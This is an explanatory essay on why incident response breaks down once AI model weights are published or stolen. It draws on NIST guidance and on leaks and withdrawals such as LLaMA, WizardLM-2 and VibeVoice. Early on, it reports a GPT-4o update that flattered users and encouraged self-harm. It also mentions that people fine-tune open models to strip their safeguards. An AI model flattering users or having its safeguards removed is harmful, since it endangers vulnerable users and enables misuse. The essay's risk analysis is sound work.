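# Incident response when AI model weights cannot be recalled

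## Incident response and model weights in brief

Incident response is the organised work of dealing with a security failure in a computer system. Responders find the failure, stop it from spreading, remove its cause and return the system to normal use. These steps require someone who controls the affected system and can fix it, but for some artificial intelligence models there is no such person. Such a model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, and once strangers have copies of that file, the developer cannot recall them.

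*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two releases by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous one. In August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone may download. According to the paper, it is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. OpenAI could not have reversed this release, because even if it had stopped offering the file, it had no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already had.

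OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o update quickly. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was pleasing people in unintended ways, including "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Late that night they edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a provider places before every conversation. On Monday they began returning everyone to the earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

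Casper and colleagues credit outside evaluators with spotting the problem, while OpenAI credits its own monitoring and its users. Either way, the discovery came after release. OpenAI's pre-release tests had looked good, but none was aimed at sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. A company that runs the model itself can recover from such a mistake. If OpenAI had released the flawed model as a downloadable file, it would probably have learned of the problem just as late, and could only have published a better version and asked people to switch.

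### Incidents and the response cycle

The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as anything observable in a system or network, such as a user sending an email. An adverse event is one with a bad consequence. A computer security incident is a narrower category, covering actual or imminent violations of an organisation's security policies, its rules on acceptable use or standard security practice. Examples include an attacker flooding a web server with requests until it crashes, or someone emailing a fake "quarterly report" that infects the computers of the people who open it.

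Cichonski and colleagues divide the handling of an incident into four phases:

1. Preparation. The organisation sets up and trains a response team, gets its tools ready, and secures its systems so that fewer incidents happen.
2. Detection and analysis. Staff notice signs of trouble, work out whether an incident has really occurred, and judge how far it reaches.
3. Containment, eradication and recovery. Responders stop the incident from spreading, remove what it left behind, such as malware and stolen accounts, and bring the affected systems back to normal operation.
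4. Post-incident activity. The organisation writes up the cause, the cost and what it should change.

The phases overlap in practice. A team clearing malware from one machine may well find it on another and have to go back to analysis.

The GPT-4o episode involved a product fault and no attack, so it would hardly count as a security incident in NIST's sense, but the response followed the same pattern. OpenAI watched early usage for two days, reduced the problem with a new system prompt, restored a version it trusted, and then published a review of what had gone wrong. It could complete the third phase because it had kept the old version and controlled the service that ran the new one.

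NIST has since replaced the 2012 guide. NIST (2025) announced on 3 April 2025 that Revision 3 was final and superseded its predecessor, and Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, explain the redesign. When the old guide appeared, incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and a team could usually finish response and recovery within a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, recovery often takes weeks or months, and an organisation often cannot afford to hold back its lessons until the end. So Nelson and colleagues gave up the circle of phases and arranged response around the six Functions of the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, NIST's general scheme for managing cyber risk. Govern, Identify and Protect cover the groundwork. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. A category called Improvement,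 which sits inside Identify, collects lessons throughout. The old phases correspond to the new Functions like this:

| Phase in the 2012 guide | Functions in Revision 3 |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, Identify (Improvement) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover, Identify (Improvement) |
| Post-incident activity | Identify (Improvement) |

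Eradication and recovery remain after the change, as activities that the Detect, Respond and Recover functions support. Nelson and colleagues also tell organisations to use whichever version of the incident response cycle suits them best, so it is still reasonable to use the 2012 names when asking which step fails in an incident involving model weights.

Revision 3 also adopts a definition of an incident from a 2014 US federal law. An incident is now an occurrence that endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system "without lawful authority", or that violates the law, security policies or acceptable use policies. Theft of weights plainly qualifies. A developer normally has the right to publish its own weights, so on a plain reading publication is not an incident. If someone later uses the published model in an attack, that is an incident for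 the victim, whose responders can clean their own network but cannot control the model.

### Weights and who controls them

Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and they determine how it behaves. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model has 116.8 billion weights. OpenAI stored most of them in a compressed format of about four bits each, so the file is 60.8 GiB (about 65 gigabytes) and fits on a cheap portable drive. Training the model took 2.1 million hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 240 years on a single chip. Anyone who copies the file gets the trained model without repeating that computation.

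Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, needs a single data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which a small firm can rent. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes, so it can run on a good laptop. OpenAI released free software for running the models along with the weights (*Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). Once installed, the model works without a connection to OpenAI, so the company cannot shut it down.

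Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes the usual method. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal answers. They then score answers the model writes itself and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model's behavior depends heavily on how answers are scored. For the April update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped make the model more flattering.

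Anyone who holds the weights can do the same with their own examples and scores. This is a large part of why developers publish weights, since a company can adapt the model to its own data, but it also lets people train safeguards away. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Safeguards outside the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers, are even easier to remove, because a user with the weights can leave them out.

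When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it warned in the model card that attackers could fine-tune the models for harm and that the company would be unable to add protections or revoke access. Before release, staff therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even this version stayed below "High" capability, a threshold in the company's own framework for severe risks. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to matching it. So although nobody can undo the release of gpt-oss-120b, it is a poor example of a dangerous one. The hard case is a model released in the same way after tests that showed more serious risks or failed to detect them.

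A hosted model runs only on its provider's servers, and users send it requests over a network. The provider can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, enforce its terms, change the model overnight or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, each holder makes those decisions for their own copy. Many people use open-weight models through companies that host them. OpenAI's launch post for gpt-oss lists fourteen deployment partners, including Amazon's cloud service and the startup Fireworks AI. These hosts can monitor their own customers and cut them off, but those customers can still download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

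The lack of central control is also much of what makes open weights valuable. Casper and colleagues say that it widens research and spreads power, and they cite the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the frontier. OpenAI adds in its post that open models help smaller organisations and poorer countries that cannot afford, or cannot adapt to, a proprietary service. Open weights also help incident responders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company ran its forensic analysis on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. With a hosted model, it would have had to send the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, to another company during the incident.

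### How developers lose control

Developers lose control of model weights when they publish them or when somebody steals or leaks them. A developer that publishes weights knows what it is releasing and when, so it can test the model and prepare beforehand. A developer gets no such notice of a theft and may need weeks to establish its extent.

The breaches at Fireworks AI show how slowly the facts can emerge. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the company discovered an intrusion on 6 October 2026 and attributed it to a financially motivated criminal group. The company first said it had found no sign that the intruders had reached customers' models or datasets. On 9 November it revised this, saying that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to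 Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Chinese-language news report, describes the incomplete models as model weights. A second intrusion had occurred on 24 October, through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines.

Fireworks revoked and replaced credentials, isolated the affected systems and tightened access to its storage, much as NIST's guidance recommends. Those measures keep intruders out of Fireworks but do nothing to a file that has already been copied. It is unclear whether these intruders took anything they could run, and an unfinished model may be worth little to them, but the measures would not have affected a copy of a finished model either. Theft may leave the weights with a single holder, while publication leaves them with thousands, which affects what responders can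 still try. Even so, the model will continue to exist if just one holder refuses to delete the weights.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model, is a borderline case because no weights are transferred. US agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The provider keeps full control of the original model and can close the accounts involved, but it cannot remove the abilities that the other firm's model has already gained.

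The importance of this problem depends on what the models can do. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, and note that developers of proprietary models have reported approaching critical risk thresholds. If both are right, responders ought to plan now for a dangerous model with freely available weights. They could prepare for it, detect its use and learn from each attack. A hospital attacked with such a model could still clean and restore its own computers, but the model would remain available to the next attacker, and responders could not undo its release. What should they do when eradication and recovery, the last steps of the response cycle, are unavailable for the model that caused the harm?

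## How eradication and recovery work, and when NIST says they cannot

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money for the key. A well-prepared victim can often recover without the attackers' help, so ransomware is a good example of what eradication and recovery involve. *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016), another NIST publication, describes a ransomware attack on a fictional organisation. Staff see pop-up messages saying that they have lost access to their data and must pay to get it back. Using monitoring tools, the organisation confirms that the ransomware has hit a large share of staff computers, and it may spread further. The organisation has a policy of not paying ransoms, because payment would encourage the criminals and might not produce the key. It therefore has to restore the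 computers itself.

### From first alarm to all-clear

The team investigates before it repairs anything. Bartock and colleagues want responders to learn roughly what the attackers are after and how they are keeping their access to the network, if they are trying to keep it. A team that skips this step may restore a machine and lose it again in the same way. In this case, the attackers want money and have reached only staff computers, so the team can keep using email. In a companion case about stolen data, the team switches to telephone calls and meetings because it can no longer trust its network. A ransom deadline can force responders to begin repairs before they know as much as they would like.

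The next step is containment (item RS.MI-01 in Revision 3). The organisation moves its infected computers to a separate network, coordinating the move to avoid alerting the attackers too early. Cichonski and colleagues also warn that a malicious program may contact another machine at regular intervals and, if disconnection makes that contact fail, may encrypt or overwrite everything on the disk.

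Eradication means deleting the malware, disabling the accounts that the attackers broke into, and finding and fixing the vulnerabilities they used. To do this, the team has to find every computer or server on its network that the attack has touched, which may take several rounds of searching. Under the 2012 guide's checklist, reprinted in Saylor Academy's *NIST SP 800-61*, handlers repeat containment and eradication for each newly discovered machine. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search may allow an incident to "continue indefinitely on other targets".

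Accounts need as much attention as malware. Bartock and colleagues point out that an organisation can rebuild its directory, the system that records who may log in to what, and still leave the intruder with an account that manages the directory. A forgotten administrator account would be enough, as would a management tool with software agents installed on the organisation's machines.

Revision 3 defines eradication loosely. Its note on the term (item RS.MI-02) begins by saying that eradication refers to "mitigating an incident's effects". Taken alone, this would cover almost any helpful act, including warning hospitals that criminals have obtained a dangerous model. The note's examples, which are the same as in the 2012 guide, are much narrower and are meant to remove the attackers' ways of getting in and staying in. It seems better to keep the word for removal, because otherwise a team could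 claim to have eradicated something that is still there.

In recovery, administrators may restore files from clean backups, rebuild machines from scratch, install patches, change passwords or tighten the firewall. Nelson and colleagues divide the work into six items, and the ransomware case has something to match each of them:

| Item in Revision 3 | What the team should do | In the ransomware case |
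|---|---|---|
| RC.RP-01 | Start the recovery plan and brief everyone with a part in it | Managers check that the team understands the situation, then announce that recovery has begun |
| RC.RP-02 | Choose the recovery actions and put them in order | The team sets targets for the share of machines restored in each 12-hour period, and may lend staff basic replacement systems |
| RC.RP-03 | Check the backups before using them | The team lists all its backups, checks that the ransomware has not encrypted them, and uses the time of infection to pick the right ones |
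| RC.RP-04 | Restore essential services in the right order and confirm normal operation with their owners | Maps of which systems depend on which supply the order |
| RC.RP-05 | Check the restored systems and fix the root causes before putting them back to work | Security staff and outside experts look for traces of the ransomware, and the team confirms that the machines work |
| RC.RP-06 | Declare the end against set criteria and write a report | The team declares the end once the ransomware has gone, the way in is closed and every affected machine is back |

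Monitoring continues after the declaration, in case the team has missed something.

Both editions of the incident guide describe recovery in terms of normal operation and clean backups. People also call the goal a "known-good state", a phrase NIST uses in its 2016 recovery guide instead. In that guide's stolen-data case, responders date the intrusion to work out the last known good state of the data, and they can trust a copy because it predates the intrusion.

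Real recoveries are less tidy than the fictional one. *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident* (Meny, 2025), written for the governor's office, describes a ransomware attack that struck the state in August 2025. Nevada paid no ransom, restored its statewide services within four weeks and recovered about 90% of the affected data. The state called the recovery complete, although the rest of the data had apparently not been recovered. This is consistent with the guidance from Bartock and colleagues, who describe recovery as a matter of degree, accept that organisations often cannot reach 100% in reasonable time, and advise them to decide in advance what will count as finished.

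Removing most copies of a leaked model is not enough, because a single remaining copy can keep all its abilities in use. Partial recovery is more useful when responders are restoring computers, since each restored machine lets another member of staff get back to work.

### What the steps take for granted

Bartock and colleagues list preconditions for an effective recovery, including a written playbook, a list of critical people and equipment, tested tools and a communications plan. These are preparations, and an organisation could make all of them and still face an incident that the steps do not fit. The steps also depend on five conditions that concern the incident itself. NIST does not set them out as a list, but they follow from what its guidance tells responders to do:

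1. Responders can list the affected systems.
2. Responders have authority over those systems.
3. A clean copy exists.
4. Responders can test whether a system is clean.
5. Restoring the systems ends the harm.

Listing the affected systems is possible because an organisation can know what it owns, and the 2016 guide recommends a full inventory of equipment, software, people and outside services. But an organisation may be unable to tell which of its offline virtual machines, which are stored software versions of whole computers, are infected. Bartock and colleagues suggest installing controls that will recognise an infected machine later and alert staff, and then ending the recovery. This shortcut is sensible because a dormant machine will presumably start up on the organisation's own network, where the controls can catch it. It would not work for a forgotten copy of a model, which can start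 up on anybody's computer.

The guidance is written for responders who have authority over the affected machines. Both editions tell them to find the affected hosts "within the organization", and Nelson and colleagues add that an incident policy should settle who may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment. The organisation can also authorise outsiders, such as an internet or cloud provider, to contain or eradicate certain incidents on its behalf. Partner organisations are usually peers with no authority over each other, so responders can exchange technical advice and pool resources with them but cannot order them to clean their machines. A developer whose weights are on strangers' computers can expect even less cooperation, because many of those strangers are not partners and some may be hostile.

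If the team has a clean copy, it can replace what it cannot repair. Bartock and colleagues stress storing backups offline or off-site, since ransomware can reach backups too, and Cichonski and colleagues tell teams to keep clean installation images of operating systems and applications. AI developers can usually keep a clean copy of a model, as OpenAI did with the earlier GPT-4o, but it helps only on machines where the responder can install it.

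To test whether a system is clean, responders look for indicators of compromise, the technical traces that an attack leaves behind. They can also use file integrity software, which computes a checksum, a short value derived from a file's contents. If somebody alters the file, the new checksum will almost certainly differ from the old one, so a responder can tell that the file has changed without understanding what the attacker did to it. Testing can fail, and if the attackers are highly sophisticated and the full range of their methods remains unknown, Nelson and colleagues say that the organisation may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system.

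A checksum is much less informative about a dangerous model. It can confirm that a file is identical to the one the developer released, but the released file may be the problem. In that case, there is no intruder's change to find, and a match shows only that the copy is as dangerous as the original.

Restoring the systems ends the harm in the fictional ransomware case, because the harm there is that staff cannot reach their files. In real cases it often does not. Nelson and colleagues' examples of incidents include attackers who use ransomware and also copy files from the systems, causing data breaches. Good backups restore access to the files but do not undo the breach.

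The stolen-data case in the 2016 guide shows that an organisation can restore its systems without undoing the harm. An intruder uses stolen credentials to take subscribers' personal and credit card information. The team removes the intruder, closes the security holes, encrypts the database and restores the data to a known good state. It then declares that restoration "has fully occurred". The organisation also prepares notices for the people affected, adds customer support staff and brings in a credit monitoring service, but the thieves still have the information.

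This matches how NIST uses the word. The Recover function in its framework concerns the assets and operations that an incident affected, and the organisation in the example has its assets and operations back. But "recovered" describes the organisation's systems, and a reader could easily think it applies to everyone the incident hurt.

### The incidents NIST calls unrecoverable

One might conclude from these steps that NIST believes every incident can end in recovery, and that AI models have exposed a gap nobody had noticed. The 2012 guide shows otherwise. Cichonski and colleagues suggest that organisations rate incidents by how much effort recovery will take, and give four categories:

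| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Regular | The team can predict the recovery time with the resources it has |
| Supplemented | The team can predict the recovery time if it gets additional resources |
| Extended | Nobody can predict the recovery time, and the team needs more resources and outside help |
| Not Recoverable | Recovery is impossible |

NIST's example of an incident that is not recoverable is one in which attackers take sensitive data and post it publicly. The table's only instruction for such an incident is to launch an investigation.

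Cichonski and colleagues write that when recovery is impossible, it makes little sense to spend limited resources on a drawn-out response, unless the effort goes into preventing a similar incident. If attackers have published gigabytes of sensitive data, the response team may pass part of the work to a more strategic group, which develops one plan to prevent future breaches and another to alert the people and organisations whose data the attackers took.

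In earlier work on data integrity, which attackers damage by changing or destroying data, NIST's cybersecurity centre could define recovery as rolling the data back to a point before the change. *Data Confidentiality* (Fisher, Craft and colleagues, 2024), a NIST guide to dealing with data breaches, finds "no such process" for undoing a loss of confidentiality, in which data reaches people not entitled to see it. Once an unauthorised person has digital data, nobody has a guaranteed way to get all the copies back. The breached organisation can then only soften the financial and reputational consequences by non-technical means, and use the lessons to prevent another breach.

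That is close to a description of leaked weights, although it refers to emails, employee files and customer records. The guide still aims, according to its subtitle, to help organisations "recover from" data breaches. In practice, this means stopping further data from escaping and finding out how much has already gone, so that the organisation knows whom it has to deal with and about what. Both steps are also worthwhile after a theft of weights, because a developer would want to know whether the thieves took a finished model or fragments of one, and whether they can come back for the rest.

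Bartock and colleagues use "unrecoverable" in another sense, to describe an event so severe that it destroys an organisation's financial viability. They suggest that organisations work out where this "point of no return" lies. A leak of weights need not come near it. The developer may keep its customers, its staff and its original copy of the model, and stay in business while the leaked copies cause damage elsewhere.

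Revision 3, which replaced the earlier guidance, contains much less on recoverability. Nelson and colleagues mention it as one of six example factors for judging how urgent an incident is, along with others such as the importance of the affected asset and the character of the attacker. They dropped the four categories, including "Not Recoverable", and the advice about not prolonging the response.

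Some recovery work still applies when model weights cannot be recalled. Organisations should still notify affected third parties of data breaches, explain publicly what they are doing to prevent a recurrence, and write up the lessons. Nelson and colleagues describe backups as particularly important for recovery when an incident affects the integrity or availability of data. They are right to leave out confidentiality, because a backup cannot make leaked data secret again.

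NIST probably still thinks some incidents are unrecoverable, although it has stopped giving them a category of their own. The change log describes a full rewrite that removed outdated material and material that other NIST or federal publications cover in more depth. NIST also says that it could no longer keep the details of incident handling current in a single document. Only fourteen months before the rewrite, NIST had stated that nobody can undo a loss of confidentiality.

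### Secrets that somebody can cancel

An organization can sometimes end the effects of a confidentiality loss even though the information remains public. If an attacker steals a password and posts it on a public forum, the owner can change it, and the server will then reject the old one. Thousands of people may have the old password, but nobody has to find the copies because they no longer give access to anything. Both editions of NIST's guide include changing passwords and disabling accounts as routine steps.

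Eradication and recovery work for a stolen password because it is useful only while a server accepts it, and the server's owner can stop accepting it. But cancelling the password does not reverse what the thief did while it was valid. If the user had the same password on another service, that service has to reject it too. And if the password unlocks an encrypted file that the thief has already copied, changing it on the server does not help, since the thief can open the file without contacting the server.

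Now suppose the attacker posts a patient's medical record. Readers don't have to go through a server, so anyone who opens the record learns the diagnosis, and the hospital cannot replace the patient's medical history. The stolen-data case in the 2016 guide involves both kinds of secret. Banks can cancel the subscribers' credit cards and send new ones, but nobody can change a subscriber's date of birth.

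Whether a stolen secret can be cancelled depends on whether the thief needs someone else's cooperation to use it. A provider can cancel a customer's access key to a hosted model within minutes, just as it can cancel a password. Weights, like a medical record, can be used without anyone's cooperation, unless the developer has found some way to make the file depend on its own server. If a single breach leaked both the key and the weights, the developer could cancel only the key.

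A leaked model also differs from a leaked medical record because people can use it to do new harm each time they run it. A record harms the person it describes mostly by revealing private information, and a second reading adds little to the first. With a model, one user might write a convincing fraudulent email today, and another might find a flaw in a company's software next month. A leaked copy could become more dangerous over time if people fine-tune it or build better tools around it. This affects how long responders should keep working on the incident.

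### When it makes sense to stop responding

The 2012 guide advises against a long response to an unrecoverable incident, with good reason. Cichonski and colleagues tell handlers to estimate the effort recovery needs and weigh it against the value it will create. If thieves have published a company's confidential price list, its competitors have probably read it by the end of the week. Spending another month hunting for copies would delay fixing the server they broke into. Most of the damage has already happened, so the company should warn whoever needs warning, fix the server and end the response.

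Even in an ordinary data breach, however, this reasoning fits the company better than its customers. Someone whose identity details are on sale may suffer fraud years later. The advice does include a plan to alert the people affected, and Bartock and colleagues also want privacy staff to identify the risks to individuals and help reduce them. But the criteria for rating an incident mostly measure the organisation's own losses, and they count harm to outsiders mainly when it also harms the organisation. In the 2012 guide, an incident's priority depends on its "business impact" and the effort needed to recover. The 2016 guide's example measures of damage include legal costs, lost sales, staff time and loss of customers' trust.

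Counting losses this way could go badly wrong with model weights. A developer whose valuable model is stolen suffers much of its own loss at once, since a rival may now have something that was very expensive to build, while a developer that publishes its weights on purpose may suffer no loss at all. In both cases, if the model is dangerous, most of the harm is still to come and will fall on people who have no connection with the developer. A response team that followed the 2012 advice and considered only its employer's losses might close the incident just as the attacks on other people were beginning.

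The advice makes an exception for work that prevents a similar incident. This probably means work that prevents future breaches, which is the example given. A developer that improves its security after a theft protects its next model, but does nothing about the one already stolen. On a more generous reading, every later attack with the leaked model would count as a similar incident, and the exception would then cover most of what anyone would want a developer to do.

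The advice is still partly right. Hunting for every copy of a widely downloaded model would probably be futile, and a developer should not assign its best people to it. Most open-weight models also do not need a long response, because they are not especially dangerous or equally capable models are already available. OpenAI's tests suggested that gpt-oss-120b belonged in this group. A long effort is justified when a model gives attackers an ability they could not easily get elsewhere and the effort can still reduce the harm, for example by detecting misuse or strengthening likely targets.

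If a single group stole the weights, the search for its computer may need to begin before the developer's own systems are clean. Cichonski and colleagues advise handlers not to be distracted by this search, which can be slow and futile, and to concentrate on containment, eradication and recovery. Their advice suits ransomware attacks, because a victim with sound backups can recover without learning who was responsible. After a theft of weights, however, the attacker's computer may hold the only copy outside the developer's control. If investigators find it before the thieves pass the file on, they have some chance of seizing it. That chance will probably shrink quickly, and even a successful seizure cannot prove that no other copy exists. But the investigation may briefly be the most valuable part of the response, so the developer should call the police at the start.

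Alerting the people affected is harder after a developer loses control of a model's weights than after a data breach. A stolen database lists the people at risk, often with their addresses. The developer of the model has no such list, because the people at risk are whoever the model's new users decide to attack.

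## Why every copy of the weights cannot be found and deleted

The developer of a leaked model can list neither its future victims nor all of its copies. To eradicate the model much as a response team eradicates malware, the developer would have to find every copy and make each holder delete it. Copies are easy to make and hide, and a single overlooked copy can be used to replace all the others.

### What a copy costs

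The size of a model file in bytes is roughly the number of parameters (the individual weights) times the number of bits used for each, divided by eight. At 4 bits each, 120 billion parameters take up about 60 gigabytes. Downloading that takes eight minutes on a connection of 1 gigabit per second and 80 minutes on a home line a tenth as fast.

Larger models are not much harder to copy. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a compilation of Hugging Face data, lists fifteen notable models released there between mid-June and mid-July 2026, ranging from 0.56 billion to 952 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the largest would take up 476 gigabytes and download in a little over an hour at gigabit speed. At 16 bits, it would take more than four hours to download and fill most of a two-terabyte drive.

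The fifteen models had 4.3 million downloads in 30 days, counting only their original pages. This is a poor estimate of the number of copies, because one automated system may download the same file many times and nobody counts the copies that people pass on afterwards.

Each copy can also be used to make more copies. If the number of copies doubled every eight minutes, one copy would become 1,024 in 80 minutes. Real copying is less orderly, but file-sharing networks work on a similar principle. A torrent is a small file that lets users download pieces of a large file from each other's computers, so the people downloading the large file also help distribute it.

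### Where the copies go

Suppose a developer publishes a model on a hosting platform and regrets it the next day. By then, copies may be in several kinds of place:

| Where the copy is | Who can see it | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's page on a hosting platform | Everyone | The developer or the platform |
| Another user's re-upload | Anyone who finds it, perhaps under a new name | That user or the platform |
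| A torrent | Anyone who joins, including investigators | Each participant, but only their own copy |
| A company that runs the model as a service | The company, while customers see only the answers | The company |
| A private disk | Its owner | Its owner |

The developer can act alone only in the first row. For a re-upload it has to persuade the platform, and for a torrent, every participant. The platform may know which accounts or network addresses downloaded the file, which gives investigators a partial list of first holders but doesn't identify people who received the file from them on a portable drive. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution in different jurisdictions, so a court order that binds one holder may not bind the next.

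Derivatives, the modified copies of a model, are harder to recognise than exact copies. Fine-tuning the weights or storing them with fewer bits changes the file's checksum, so a search for exact matches will miss it. Some people publish only an adapter, a small file of changes that a user applies to the original model. Deleting the original from a platform does not remove the adapters, which still work for anyone who kept the original on disk.

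### Three attempts to take a model back

According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta offered its LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. The four models ranged from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. A week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop soon found the model available through various torrents. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers.

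Meta also sent takedown requests. In one dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub, a site for sharing code, to remove a repository called llama-dl, and stated that all or most of the repository's forks (copies made by other GitHub users) also infringed Meta's rights. GitHub applied the request to the whole network of 403 repositories. Some of these may have held only instructions for getting the weights from somewhere else, since Meta complained of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of its model.

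Removal from GitHub is not always final. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, a user can contest a copyright takedown, and GitHub will restore the content after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner has begun legal action.

The takedowns did not remove the torrents or the copies on people's own computers. Users had quickly adapted LLaMA to ordinary hardware, and one ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook Pro. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

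The smallest LLaMA model is still on Hugging Face, where an account named huggyllama hosts it as *llama-7b*. Its 6.74 billion parameters take up about 13.5 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which can be downloaded in less than two minutes over a gigabit connection. The account asks people to use the file only if Meta has already given them access and they have lost their copy or cannot convert it. The page shows 193,615 downloads in a month and lists 590 adapters and 17 fine-tuned versions. It seems unlikely that all of those downloads met the account's conditions.

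This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The page is public and Hugging Face could remove it in minutes, so it probably remains up more because it is tolerated than because it is hard to find. The LLaMA case shows that a few takedown requests did not stop a leak, but it does not show what a determined owner could do about the visible copies or how many hidden ones exist.

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 much faster, within hours of announcing it. alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* reproduces the original announcement, dated 15 April 2024, beside a re-uploaded copy of the model. On 16 April the developers said, in a post reproduced by Android Authority, that they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required check for offensive or harmful output. By then several people had downloaded the model and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because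 It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that the model "effectively can never be removed from the internet".

One copy was already running as a commercial service. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes how the hosting company put the model online as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" almost as Microsoft was withdrawing it. Anyone searching for Microsoft's name would have missed that copy. The model later remained on sale under its own name. OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024) lists it at 62 cents per million tokens (word fragments), and because the service is hosted, customers do not need a computer that can run the model.

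OpenAI took several days to notice and reverse its flawed GPT-4o update. WizardLM-2 was public for only a few hours, but people had copied it by the time it was withdrawn. To stop copies from spreading, a developer that publishes weights would have to notice a fault, agree on what to do and withdraw the file before the first few strangers finished downloading it, and even then it would need luck.

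In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew another model, the largest version of its text-to-speech model VibeVoice, saying that people had used VibeVoice in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. According to the mirror *vibevoice-models*, Microsoft removed the model on 5 September, a day after a user uploaded the copy that supplies the mirror's files. Other users date the removal to 4 September, so the user may have uploaded the copy to preserve the model after Microsoft removed it. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face still offers smaller versions.

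VibeVoice also shows a legal limit on removing copies. Microsoft released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and share them, and the maintainers of the mirror point out that the licence remains in force. Meta could at least argue that LLaMA's distributors had no permission. A developer that has given everyone permission probably has no grounds for a copyright complaint against people who rely on it, even if the developer later changes its mind.

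Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because it had skipped a test, not because it had found the model dangerous, and none of the three withdrawals led to the effort to delete copies that a catastrophically dangerous model might prompt. Platforms and police would presumably cooperate more and faster against such a model, but some people would also try harder to keep the file and have more reason to hide it.

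### The odds of deleting everything

Suppose that *n* copies exist and responders delete each one with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The chance that they delete every copy is *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 1,000, this is about one in 23,000, and on average ten copies would survive. To have even a 50% chance of deleting all 1,000, responders would need to reduce the chance of missing each copy to about one in 1,400.

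The independence assumption is certainly false. GitHub acted against 403 repositories because of one letter, so the outcomes for those repositories were linked. If 403 of the 1,000 copies were either all deleted or all missed, there would be only 598 separate chances of failure, and the odds of complete deletion would improve to about one in 400. In the extreme case, where one platform holds every copy and deletes either all or none of them, the chance of complete deletion is 0.99.

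Trying to delete the weights may increase the number of copies, because news of a withdrawal can prompt people to save a file they would otherwise have ignored. Copies also differ greatly in how hard they are to delete. A platform may remove a re-upload the same afternoon, while responders may have almost no chance of finding a copy on an unplugged drive.

The figure of 0.00004 assumes that deletions are independent, so nobody should take it literally. Even without that assumption, the chance of deleting every copy cannot be greater than the chance of deleting the copy that is hardest to delete. A response plan that relies on complete deletion therefore depends on deleting the most stubborn holder's copy, and the developer has probably never heard of that holder.

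Deleting most copies may still be worth the effort. Casper and colleagues accept that withdrawing a model from service can make it much less accessible, and a casual user may give up after finding a few dead links. Deletion should be judged by how much it reduces the number of people who use the model.

### Who holds the weights

These odds depend heavily on how many people hold the file and whether the developer knows who they are. When a developer learns that its model is dangerous, it may hold the only copies, one or a few thieves may also have the weights, or the weights may be public.

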